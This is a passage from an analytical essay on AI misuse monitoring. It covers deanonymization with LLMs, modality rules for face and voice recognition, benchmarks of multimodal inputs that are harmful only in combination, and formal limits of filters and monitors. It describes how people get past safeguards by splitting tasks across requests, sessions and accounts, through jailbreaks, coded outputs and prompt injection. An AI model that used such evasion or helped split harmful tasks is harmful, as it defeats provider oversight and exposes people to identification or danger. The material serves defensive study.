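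The department cut ties with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. A San Francisco judge found one version of that designation unlawful in August 2026. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The lawsuits were about the label and have not settled whether agencies need a warrant to analyse bought data. A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a law, because an agency can take the same records to another company's model. Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three competitors in March to ask whether they prohibit government customers from analysing such data.

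### Naming people from their old posts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much AI can now recover from old, harmless-looking data. It tested whether language models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Recall and precision here refer to matched people, not flagged misuse.

The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their real LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description based on each user's posts. The agent identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its guesses were right. In most of the remaining cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

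In a larger test, the task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, or about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. A method adapted from a well-known study of Netflix ratings, published long before language models, reached 0.1% recall. Both methods used the same posts, so the improvement came only from the analysis.

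Two tests on Reddit, a discussion site, are directly relevant to stored data. In one, Lermen and colleagues split users' comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and treated them as separate accounts. With 10,000 candidates, the system matched about a third of the pairs at 99% precision, so opening a new account after a long break may not prevent someone from being linked to their earlier comments. The other test matched people across film forums. At 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

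These results probably overstate how easily the system would identify a careful person. People who link their real profiles may not have tried to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that actual recall could be lower. The main tests also guaranteed that every person had a match to find, and precision falls when matches are rare, as it does for misuse monitors. If only a fraction π of people have one, then

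precision = π·T / (π·T + π·F + (1 − π)·N),

where T is the rate of correct matches and F the rate of wrong matches among people who have a match, and N is the rate at which the system names someone for a person who has none. Suppose T is 45% and both error rates are 0.5%. Precision is 99% if everyone has a match, but only about 47% if one person in a hundred does.

An attacker can compensate by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system would still have at least 9% recall at 90% precision if one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires the system to falsely match no more than about one in a million people who have no real match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. The results for large groups with many real matches are much better supported.

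Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block this misuse with guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because the work consists of "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks". A recruiter comparing job applicants might make similar requests. In an earlier experiment on redacted interviews with scientists, a researcher named Li got past a model's safeguards by splitting the task and identified six of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried the same interviews without splitting the task. Their agent identified nine of 33 scientists, apparently misidentified two, and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. The safeguards may have prevented some identifications, but the count does not separate refusals from cases where the agent could not find the person.

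Encrypted messages have a similar weakness. An eavesdropper who can't read them today can store them until a quantum computer, or some other advance, breaks the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Switching to stronger encryption protects new messages but not copies already stored, so anything that must stay secret for decades needs stronger encryption now.

### Deletion, purpose limits and controlled queries

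Deletion is in principle the most complete remedy, since no future tool can analyse deleted data. Baltimore had promised to delete unanalysed images after 45 days, but the contract set out no process for doing so. The Fourth Circuit described an outside audit, which was not part of the evidence. It found that the contractor kept everything for the first three months because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the system. After that, the contractor kept a whole day's images if a police request matched any of them. There were so many cases that it kept the images from most days.

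When Baltimore purged the archive in early 2021, it kept 953,337 cropped images along with the investigators' reports. Keeping some of this was reasonable, because defence lawyers might need the images as much as prosecutors. Short deadlines can also destroy useful evidence. If Google had erased location records after two weeks, the Virginia police would have applied too late. A deadline also doesn't limit what police can learn before it arrives, which in Baltimore was up to 45 days of everyone's daytime movements.

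Since July 2025, Google has stored users' location histories on their devices instead of centrally, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. It received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. This approach does not depend on anyone remembering to delete a central archive, but it works only when the company can provide its service without one.

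Purpose limits are easier to accept because the data can still be used for its original job. Baltimore restricted analysis to murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. This excluded petty crime but did little to protect bystanders. In one investigation, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. The audit also found that once the contractor had saved images for one case, nothing stopped police from requesting them for another. To enforce a purpose limit, someone has to check each new use of the data against it, which in practice means controlling queries.

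Authorising and logging each query is the best fit for data that is collected now and analysed later, because the check happens just before the revealing result appears. The check can also take account of tools that nobody had when the data was collected. It matters a great deal who gives the approval. The Virginia magistrate approved all three stages of the geofence search in advance, and the police then decided which users to investigate further. A separate approval before Google released any names would have let a judge examine that choice.

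Logs are useful in themselves. They can expose a series of queries that each look harmless alone, like the two payroll questions about Maria's department. Without the FBI's count of its Section 702 queries, nobody outside the bureau could have known that the number had fallen by 95% or that it was rising again.

Both measures require a custodian who controls access to the data. Google and the FBI can do this for their own archives, but nobody can do it for forum posts that thousands of people have already copied. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which would slow new collection but not affect existing copies. They also suggest that AI companies monitor how customers use their models. The company running the model may be the only outsider able to notice someone analysing copied posts, and it may see only a request for a summary.

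## Rules about text, images, video and voice

A company or police department writes a modality rule by choosing a form of input or output, deciding who may use it and for what, and usually adding exceptions. The rule restricts that form to address a broader concern. For example, a ban on live video is mostly meant to stop police from scanning whole crowds, and a ban on naming people from their faces protects strangers who never agreed to be identified.

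### Still images and video in Detroit

Detroit's police commissioners voted eight to three to limit face recognition to still images (Cwiek, 2019, *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy*). Police had first wanted an exception for scanning faces live during credible terrorism threats. They dropped it before the vote, according to the Associated Press' *Facial recognition policy plan revised by Detroit police*.

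The commissioners approved a revised text in May 2024. It is part of a settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which ended a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. Officers may not use face recognition on live streams, on recorded videos from any source, or on mobile devices. They may use it on a still image, "including still images captured from video". An officer can therefore pause a shop's security recording, save the frame that shows the suspect and submit it. The restriction to stills excludes very little by itself, because a camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 possible stills an hour.

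The directive's conditions on each search limit police more than its video ban does. An officer needs reasonable suspicion that the search will help investigate a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. An examiner must reject the request unless there is reasonable suspicion that the person pictured had a role in the crime. A second examiner and a supervisor must then agree on any lead. Together these conditions prevent police from running every passer-by through the database. The video ban also covers old recordings, so it doesn't loosen after a day as the EU's timing rule does. The directive is less clear about an officer who saves a frame from a live feed and submits it at once. It bans surveillance of the public through any camera but sets no minimum age for a still.

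Limiting police to still images did not prevent wrongful arrests. The news site BridgeDetroit lists the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police misidentified in February 2023, more than three years after the rule began. The rule also did not cause the later fall in searches, since it applied throughout. Officers submitted 115 requests in 2020. The Detroit Police Department (2025) counted 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, and BridgeDetroit reports nine in 2025. Police attribute the fall to the settlement's stricter evidence rules, which forbid an arrest when the only evidence is a match and a witness picking the same person from a lineup. The city promised not to weaken protections for four years, but only those added or changed since April 2021, so the promise may not cover the older still-image rule.

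### Faces and voices in company rules

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services sets similar limits. It bars police forces worldwide from using the services for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn or dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The clause restricts both the timing and the device, so it doesn't cover fixed cameras or recorded body-camera footage.

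Other clauses close much of the gap. State and local police in the United States may not use the services for face recognition at all. No customer may identify people in "real-time or near real-time" without their consent, and only customers with special approval may identify people by face or voice. A police force outside the United States with that approval might still be able to search the day's body-camera recordings in the evening. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, an earlier version of the terms for one service, Azure OpenAI, barred every user from identifying people by their faces, and a 2024 revision then singled out US police for a complete ban.

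Microsoft restricts access to its dedicated face recognition service according to the result a customer wants. Any customer can use it to detect whether a picture contains a face, but only vetted customers with an approved purpose can use it to identify the person. Both functions take the same photograph, so changing the format doesn't help a user get around the restriction.

The company's rules on synthetic voices use the way a recording is made as a proxy for consent. If an app lets the public copy their own voices, each person must read a newly generated script inside the app, and the app may not accept old recordings. Someone who has only downloaded another person's speeches would struggle to meet this requirement, unless they had already cloned the voice with another tool and used the clone to read the script.

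Developers also train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that accepts speech, describes training it to refuse to identify people by voice but still name the source of famous quotations. The model could attribute a recording of the opening of the Gettysburg Address to Lincoln, because the words identify him, but should not name a celebrity from a recording of a random sentence.

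### Combining permitted forms

Rules against identifying people from their faces have the same gap. Suppose a photo shows a woman giving a talk at a conference. A model that declines to name her from her face can still read "Main Hall, 2 p.m." on the screen behind her and check the public programme for who spoke there at that time. A model that refused to read signs or search programmes would be far less useful, particularly to blind people.

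In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this on strangers. They combined commercially available camera glasses with existing online services and could find the names of people they met in public. The glasses supplied video, the matching used still pictures, and the wearer received text. Several companies made the parts, so no single company's rule covered the whole chain. The students did not release their software.

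A few months later, in February 2025, Microsoft merged three older codes into the one that now bans near-real-time identification without consent. The ban would cover such glasses if they relied on a Microsoft service, but it does not apply to other companies' face search engines. The timing is weak evidence that the demonstration influenced the code, because Microsoft was consolidating existing rules.

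### Safe alone, unsafe together

Making separate text and image filters stricter is a poor remedy for cases like the quiz player's French flag, which got past both. Suppose a user of a family app uploads a photo of chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, and asks, "Can my dog have this?" To prevent a dangerous answer, separate filters would have to block every picture of chocolate or every question about dogs.

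Adding up the two filters' risk scores doesn't work either. Popcorn can choke a toddler, but a little plain popcorn is fine for a dog, and a toddler can eat a piece of chocolate. If the app flags any pair whose total is above a threshold *t*, it needs

chocolate + dog > *t* and popcorn + toddler > *t*,

but also

chocolate + toddler ≤ *t* and popcorn + dog ≤ *t*.

The first line requires the four scores to total more than 2*t*, and the second requires them to total at most 2*t*. No set of scores satisfies both, so a safety check has to examine the picture and the question together. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the problem as one where each part has low risk, but the risk of the pair is not the sum of the parts' risks.

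*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, the first benchmark for pairs of images and text that are harmless separately but unsafe together. It has 167 cases written by people and 102 written with AI help, across nine areas such as self-harm, crime and privacy. The AI-assisted method started from 2,000 photos and yielded only those 102 cases. The safety filters of two commercial services rated about 95% of the inputs harmless. The researchers gave the human-written cases to 15 models, and human judges assessed the answers. GPT-4V, the best model, answered safely in 53% of cases, and the median for the others was about 24%.

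Later benchmarks are larger and separate the possible causes of failure. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people rate 8,187 real photos, their accompanying texts and each photo-text pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5. The five they examined in detail were right about 90% of the time when the photo, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When a safe photo and a safe text made an unsafe pair, the models were right 20% to 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the photo and the text correctly, so better image recognition alone would not have fixed those errors.

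*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of pictures with printed captions that make them harmful. Many of the pictures also appear with a harmless caption. GPT-5.5 scored 81 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and six open models scored between 46 and 67. Guessing gives 50. The open models usually described the picture and caption correctly but often failed to explain why the combination was harmful.

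SIUO measured safe answers, while the later tests measured correct labels on different material, so the change in scores from 53 to 81 isn't evidence of a trend.

### What joint checking gains

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct comparison of ordinary filters with joint checking. They studied sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful together. They tested commercial moderation services, general models and MiShield, a small model they had trained for the task, on 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets.

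| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| Tencent moderation service | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| MiShield | 92% | 10% |

The moderation services accept one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image. This made the task harder, lowering GPT-5.4's recall from 76% to 59%. That is still about twice the best service's recall, which suggests that a checker needs to receive all the pictures and also reason about how they relate.

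At these error rates, joint checking would flag many harmless uploads from ordinary users. If 100 of 10,000 picture sets were harmful, MiShield would catch 92 of them but also flag about 966 harmless sets, so only about 9% of the flagged sets would be harmful. The false-positive rate might be lower on everyday uploads, because the harmless sets served partly to test whether models wrongly detect a harmful story.

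MiShield's recall may also be lower on other data, since its training and test cases came from the same collection. Saha and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection often did badly on others. One scored 81 on its own test set and 47 and 50 on two unfamiliar ones. The comparison may also overstate how well the three large general models perform, because Lv and colleagues used those models to label some of the cases, accepting a label automatically when all three agreed.

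An approach that needs fewer resources is to have a model describe each part in words before it judges the combination. In tests by Saha and colleagues, this raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4. Palaskar and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step instructions helped some weaker models and made almost no difference to stronger ones. When Liu and colleagues rewrote picture-and-text requests as single sentences with the same meaning, models often handled the sentences better. Converting everything to text therefore seems a reasonable way to help a weak checker, though a description can leave out the detail that matters.

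Instructions can also shift a model between too strict and too lax without improving its judgment. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusal rate fell from 62% to 10% on borderline requests, but also from 91% to 54% on unsafe ones. A checker that judges the parts together has to receive all of them, and it may not if the user sends the picture and the question in separate messages.

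### Whether a rule that people can bypass still helps

Defenders of modality rules can accept all of this and still argue that the rules make misuse slower and rarer. If getting around a refusal to name faces takes ten minutes per person, someone determined to identify one stranger will spend the ten minutes, but identifying a crowd of 5,000 would take more than 800 hours. In Detroit, the paperwork and the two examiners have a similar effect, and the police ran about a hundred searches a year even before the settlement.

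The argument depends on people doing the extra work by hand. The Harvard students automated it, and the agent that identified forum users for Lermen and colleagues cost a few dollars per attempt. Once software converts one form to another, a modality rule does little to limit scale. Detroit's requirement that two examiners and a supervisor approve each lead would still limit scale, because it applies whatever the form of the input.

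Detroit's figures are not enough to determine how much the still-image rule achieves. A proper test would count the people police identified by every route and compare Detroit with similar cities that allow searches of video. Officers can also ask the Michigan State Police to run a search. Detroit police include those requests in their monthly reports but do not record how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, they estimated that the records would cost $1,000. BridgeDetroit was still waiting for a narrower set of records when it published its report in 2026.

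Researchers could test how well an AI model's refusal to name people from photos protects them. Participants would try to identify volunteers who had agreed to it. Half would get a model that names people from photos and half a model that declines, and everyone could use any other tool. The researchers would record how many volunteers each group identified, how long it took and what it cost. They would then need to repeat the test with an automated agent and a thousand faces. If refusals slowed people down but barely slowed the agent, refusals would deter casual curiosity but offer little protection against mass identification.

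## Why checking each step alone cannot catch the whole

A picture and a question can be harmless apart and harmful together, and the same is true of a series of requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* states the condition formally. A user with a harmful goal *h* sends requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. Together they achieve the goal, but no single request does:

{*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ} ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*,

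where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". In the benchmark, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. The condition excludes only single requests that are enough. Four of seven requests might already achieve the goal.

Suppose a town runs a treasure hunt with a prize in one of 16 lockers, arranged in four rows and four columns. An app gives each player one hint, either the row or the column. Getting both hints is cheating, because together they identify the locker. A filter that checks only the current request receives the same question, "Which row?", from an honest player and from a cheat who already knows the column. Allowing the question lets the cheat find the prize, while refusing it denies honest players their hint. A cleverer filter would not help, because the meaning of the question is already clear.

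Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a general limit for monitors that judge one record at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the harmless requests that a filter allows and the harmful ones that it blocks. It can never exceed

½ + ½ · TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the shares of harmless and harmful requests that fall into any one set. If both groups send the same requests equally often, TV is 0 and the filter can only guess.

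In the treasure hunt, suppose 60% of honest players ask for the row and 40% for the column, while cheats ask for each equally often. TV is then 0.1, so no filter can exceed 55%. The filter that reaches 55% allows every row question and refuses every column question. It stops all the cheats, because they need both hints, but it also turns away 40% of honest players.

Real monitors can fall well short of the limit. In Xu's tests, nine language models averaged 60.9% on cases where TV was 1, while a simple 20-line program scored 100%. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the gap. When TV was 0, the models stayed at chance even with this advice, because no monitor can do better in that case.

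*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* works out the price of stopping an attack. A defender can ruin a task by blocking any one necessary step, so the cheapest choice is the step that the fewest ordinary users request. If *D* ordinary users request that step for each attacker who does, and the defender refuses *B* of them on average, the attacker's lowest possible success rate is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

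With 100 honest players and one cheat, *D* is 40. Refusing 20 honest players stops the cheat half the time, and refusing all 40 stops the cheat every time. The formula assumes the attacker tries each step once and nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from the others. The researchers collected 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. To stop every task in that data, a defender would have to refuse 17.5% of the harmless requests.

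Instead of fully answering or refusing, a model can sometimes give a limited explanation that leaves out whatever would help someone do harm, as *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) suggests. People disagree about whether to refuse ambiguous requests. In the paper's user study, the share inclined to refuse ranged from 13% to 73% across seven of them. But a limited explanation helps little against a well-split task, because a step like the hint "row two" has no dangerous part to leave out.

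### Filters on single outputs

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter on a model's individual outputs can guarantee safety. They define such a filter as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces anything else with permitted text, such as a refusal.

Their argument draws partly on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general method can decide from a program's text how the program will behave. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort every possible program into permitted and forbidden. Coded text causes a similar problem. If the model can write in a code that the user knows and the filter doesn't, any harmless-looking answer might have a forbidden meaning. A filter that must block forbidden meanings in every code then has to block everything or nothing.

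Both results are weaker in practice. The researchers acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although the task remains hard, as virus detection shows. The argument about codes requires a model that accurately follows instructions for using a code, which models in 2023 often could not do without extra tools.

Even a filter that understands every answer perfectly can miss a task that has been split up. In what the researchers call a *mosaic prompt*, a user collects permitted pieces in separate sessions and assembles them elsewhere. The filter can guarantee that each piece is permitted, but it has no access to the other pieces or the plan for joining them. Severely restricting the outputs doesn't solve this, because an app that could answer only "yes" or "no" could still reveal one of 16 lockers in four answers.

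Splitting a task works only if the user knows which pieces to request and how they fit together. A service that supplies single letters doesn't help anyone obtain a secret recipe, because the user would need the recipe to know which letters to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues also left out monitors that combine many inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's internal state. They recommended that developers treat misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring instead of relying on better text classifiers.

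### Measuring what answers give away

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replaced the question of whether an answer is permitted with the question of how much it helps. They call their measure *impermissible information leakage*. It compares the probability that an attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after using the service:

leakage = *p*(after) · log [*p*(after) / *p*(before)].

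The logarithm measures how much more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% both become nine times as confident. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is about 2.9 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

The researchers tested this on 99 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, chosen because a safety filter flagged them. Small models tried to answer the questions with help from a larger, filtered model. Splitting the questions leaked more information than a standard *jailbreak*, an attempt to trick the larger model into answering outright. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. With one of the small models, average leakage on biology was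 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15, so counting only forbidden outputs would have made the jailbreak look more dangerous.

A provider cannot know in advance what an attacker will ask, so Glukhov and colleagues use *expected* leakage, an average over the answers that might come back. Suppose a safeguard keeps it below ε for every single question. After *k* questions in separate sessions,

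total expected leakage ≤ *k*ε + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how far the answers are related to each other beyond their shared connection to the secret.

In the treasure hunt, every locker starts with a probability of 1/16. A row hint leaves four lockers at ¼ each. Each of the four contributes ¼ · log₂ 4 = 0.5 bits, so the hint leaks 2 bits. A column hint also leaks 2 bits. Together, the two hints identify the locker with certainty and leak 1 · log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Here the dependence term is zero, so the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each hint.

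The leaks from single answers don't always add up to the leak from the whole. Suppose the app gives the row in code, by adding a secret number from one to four and wrapping from four back to one. To someone who considers all four secret numbers equally likely, neither the coded row nor the secret number alone reveals anything about the real row. Each answer leaks 0 bits, so *k*ε is zero, yet the two together leak 2 bits, all of it in the dependence term. A filter that measured the leakage of each answer perfectly would allow both. Even a very strict limit on single answers therefore can't guarantee a limit on the whole.

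### What it costs to limit leakage

Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that keeps leakage below ε by randomly withholding answers. It gives the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing question would leak *L* bits, setting *t* = ε/*L* is enough. If an empty reply is worth nothing, the service keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness.

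If the hunt's organisers want two hints to leak at most 1 bit in total, each can leak at most 0.5 bits on average (ε = 0.5). A hint leaks 2 bits, so the app can answer only a quarter of the time (*t* = ¼), and three out of four honest players who ask for a hint get nothing. The cap also holds only on average, so one cheat in 16 still gets both hints and knows the locker for certain. If cheats can ask each question ten times, about 89% of them get both. To keep the 1-bit cap over those 20 questions, the app would have to answer only 2.5% of the time.

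Other safeguards might waste less, but the researchers prove a limit that applies to all of them. Apart from the small allowance ε, an honest user can learn only things that are unrelated to the forbidden answer or that point towards permitted answers. Someone who asks when the lockers open need not lose anything. The limit affects people whose legitimate questions overlap with the forbidden subject, such as a chemistry student who asks about a dangerous reaction in order to avoid it.

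Limiting leakage also slows attackers down. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculate how many questions an attacker needs to identify one of *K* equally likely answers. If each question leaks at most *I* bits and the attacker accepts a failure rate of δ, the number is at least

[(1 − δ) · log₂ *K* − 1] / *I*.

With a million possible answers and a failure rate of 1%, the attack takes about 190 questions if each leaks 0.1 bits, and about 1,870 if each leaks 0.01 bits. Cutting the leakage to a tenth makes the attack ten times longer, but that may hardly matter if software asks the questions. To stop the attack, the provider has to cap the number of questions per person, which requires a record of who has asked what.

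### Enforcers that remember

Computer security has an older and more encouraging result about monitors with a memory. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before it breaks a rule. In his example, a program may read files and may send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file.

Schneider's monitor is a *security automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. This one starts in the state "no file read", where the program may send freely. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to its only other state, "file read", where no rule allows sending, so an attempt to send halts the program. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file. The treasure-hunt app could do the same by marking each player who has had a hint and refusing a second one. That would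 stop a cheat who has only one account, without disadvantaging honest players.

Schneider also showed which rules such monitors can enforce. A violation must be visible at a definite step in a single run of the program, and later steps must not be able to undo it. Basin et al. (2012) give the example of rules that grant access based on a user's history. A monitor cannot enforce "Every customer is served eventually", because however long a customer has waited, service might still come.

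A monitor can't enforce a ban on leaking information either, because whether a message reveals a file's contents depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor sees only what the program did send. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no sending after reading", but that rule also stops someone who reads the lunch menu and then emails a colleague about a meeting. An outcome rule against helping users work out something dangerous probably has the same problem. To enforce it from a user's history, someone has to list the forbidden combinations, and the list will include some harmless combinations and miss some dangerous ones.

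Financial firms have used a history-based rule for decades. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) put it into mathematical form. The rule prevents an analyst from advising one company while holding confidential information about its competitor. The system groups competing companies together and lets each analyst open the files of only one company per group. An analyst who has opened Oil Company A's files may still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. The analyst could have chosen either oil company at first, but opening one company's files blocks access to the other's. The system keeps a table of who has opened each file and uses it to decide whether to allow each request.

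Under such a wall, a firm needs at least five analysts to cover a group of five competing car makers, and more if some analysts choose the same company. Information could also leak indirectly if an analyst copied Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash therefore barred analysts from writing to one company's files while they can read another's confidential data, unless that data is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from.

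*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* includes a comparable ideal case for AI services. The researchers gave a reference monitor the exact list of pieces each task needs and the true record of who received each answer. The monitor blocked only the piece that would have completed a task, and this stopped every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

These guarantees all assume that the monitor observes every relevant step and attributes it to the right actor. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. Brewer and Nash insisted on attaching the history to the person, because if the system kept a separate history for each program an analyst used, the analyst could open Oil Company A's files in one program and Oil Company B's in another. Their table records only what people open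 on the computer, so two analysts can defeat it by talking over lunch.

An AI service is in a weaker position than the bank, because it may know only an account name. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a service that cannot link accounts can detect a coordinated campaign from the requests only when no group of ordinary users looks equally unusual.

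### Rare misuse among many users

Even when a service has a complete history of requests and knows who made each one, it rarely has an exact list of forbidden combinations. Its monitor has to estimate which combinations are misuse, so it will wrongly flag some ordinary users. On a large service, these wrongly flagged users can outnumber the real misusers by a thousand to one.

Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to misusers, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Then

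true flags = 0.90 × 10 = 9,

false flags = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000,

precision = 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%.

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, finding the nine flagged misusers takes almost 1,700 hours. Raising recall to 100% would add only one correct flag. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about nine in a million.

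Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson took studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. A monitor with poor precision may therefore catch fewer misusers than its recall implies, because reviewers have stopped taking its alarms seriously.

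Benchmarks can hide this. The main set of split tasks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones, and the researchers report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but at 10% the service with a million accounts would flag about 100,000 innocent ones.

Making a stateless filter stricter is therefore an inefficient way to compensate for what it can't detect. False alarms also accumulate over a session. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, about 39% of harmless sessions with 50 requests will contain at least one flag.

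A second check on the flagged accounts can raise precision from 0.09% to about 7.5%. This assumes that it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check. About 8 misusers and 100 innocent accounts would then remain flagged. A third such check would raise precision to 88%. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap, because if one model flags a toxicology student, another model that reads the same messages probably will too. A check that uses different evidence, such as proof of university enrollment, is more likely to clear the accounts that the first check wrongly flagged.

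## Tasks split within one conversation

A monitor is most likely to catch a split task when one user sends every step in the same conversation, because all the evidence is in one transcript and the provider doesn't have to link the steps. In tests for *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a monitor with a modest false-positive rate caught nearly every cybersecurity task whose steps arrived in sequence, but only 20% of those spread over separate agents.

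A *sequential monitor* rereads the conversation each time it grows and scores how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful goal. The monitor is usually a language model, often a small one. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the conversation or alerts a reviewer. The score should stay low when a treasure-hunt player asks for the row, then jump when the same player later asks for the column, because the transcript now contains both questions. The monitor keeps nothing once the conversation ends, so following a user between sessions requires a stored record.

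Rereading takes more computing than reading each message once. If a conversation has *n* messages of equal length, the monitor processes

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

messages in total. For 30 messages that is 465 instead of 30. Providers can reduce the cost by using a small model or by saving the work already done on earlier text.

### DecomposedHarm

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested this design in 2025 on DecomposedHarm, a human-checked collection of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, their monitor read only the user's messages. Chen's team compared ten models as monitors. A small model given worked examples, or asked to reason step by step, did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into a task made it harder to recognise.

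The models in that study are now old. Its scoring also gave a monitor full credit for a flag at any point up to the step that made the goal achievable. A monitor could therefore get full credit for flagging the first message, even if there was nothing to recognise yet.

### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by three researchers at the University of Oxford, measures whether a monitor raises a flag and when it first does so. The researchers took the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, which contain only user messages, and had Google's open model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. The main set has 1,165 split and harmless tasks. Another 582 transcripts are split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in, and in 1,644 the agent eventually refuses. The other 2,828 test *prompt injection*, where a web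 page or email contains instructions that the agent may follow as if the user had written them.

The *harm window* runs from the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful to the tool call that carries out the overall goal. Suppose someone cheats at a treasure hunt using an agent with access to the organisers' shared drive. At message 8 the agent draws a map of the lockers. At message 12 it announces that it will open the organisers' private answer sheet, and at message 20 it claims the prize in the cheater's name. The window runs from message 12 to message 20. A flag on the map is early, because any player might want a map, and a flag at message 22 is too late to stop the claim. In the benchmark's split tasks, the median window is ten messages and the longest is 60.

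The boundaries of these windows are somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked where each one starts, and a second model that repeated this on 40 transcripts chose the same starting message in 27.

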